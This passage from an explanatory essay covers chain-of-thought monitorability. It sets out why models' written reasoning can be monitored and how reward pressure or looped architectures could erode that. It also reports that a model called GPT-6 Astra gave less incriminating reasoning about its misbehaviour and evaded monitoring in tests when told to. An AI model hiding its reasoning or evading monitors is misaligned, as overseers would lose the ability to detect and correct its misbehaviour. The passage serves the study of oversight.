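Models depend less on these internal representations when they write out their reasoning. Suppressing the word directions harmed Sonnet 4.5's performance on school maths problems much less when it worked step by step in writing than when it answered directly. Overseers can read this written reasoning without a decoder. Its vocabulary comes from the human text the model learned from, so it is the closest thing people and models already have to a shared vocabulary.

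Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why the text a model writes can reveal its real reasoning. Most leading models are transformers, in which information passes through a fixed number of layers for each token. A result from a late layer can return to an earlier layer only through the text the model writes, so a long enough chain of steps, each depending on the last, must pass through that text. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

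This argument shows that some of the reasoning must be in the text, but not that people can understand it. A model could use familiar words with entirely different meanings. Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly do not, because their early training on human text gives them a strong tendency to use words as people do. They call the opportunity fragile and describe four ways in which it could disappear:

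- Training that rewards only correct final answers gives a model no incentive to keep its reasoning readable.
- Rewarding the reasoning itself, for example for its style, may make it a less faithful record of how the model reached an answer.
- Rewards for attractive final answers may also change the reasoning, because the same network writes both.
- New kinds of model may be able to reason at length in their activations without writing anything down.

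There is some evidence of the first problem. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models drifted away from legible English when researchers rewarded them for outcomes. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" in its written reasoning in ways that were hard to interpret. Like the agents' jargon in the Hugging Face incident, these words may be unfamiliar names for familiar concepts. A reader would need to study how a model used them before concluding that they expressed alien concepts.

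*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates two properties that overseers need. Legibility is how well a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the chain of thought. Strange vocabulary reduces legibility, while omitting steps reduces coverage even if the rest is clear.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to a passage of the card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. This is closer to a loss of coverage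 than of legibility, so it is not evidence that Astra reasons in words people cannot understand.

OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol, and that it evaded monitoring in some tests where it was told to do so. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hid reasoning in ordinary, unrelated text, and reports that it was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging, but if the flagging system relied partly on written reasoning, less revealing reasoning could also have lowered the count. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

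Changes in design could remove more of the reasoning from the text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at OpenAI's reported use of looped transformers. These pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, so they can take more steps before writing a word. The experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.
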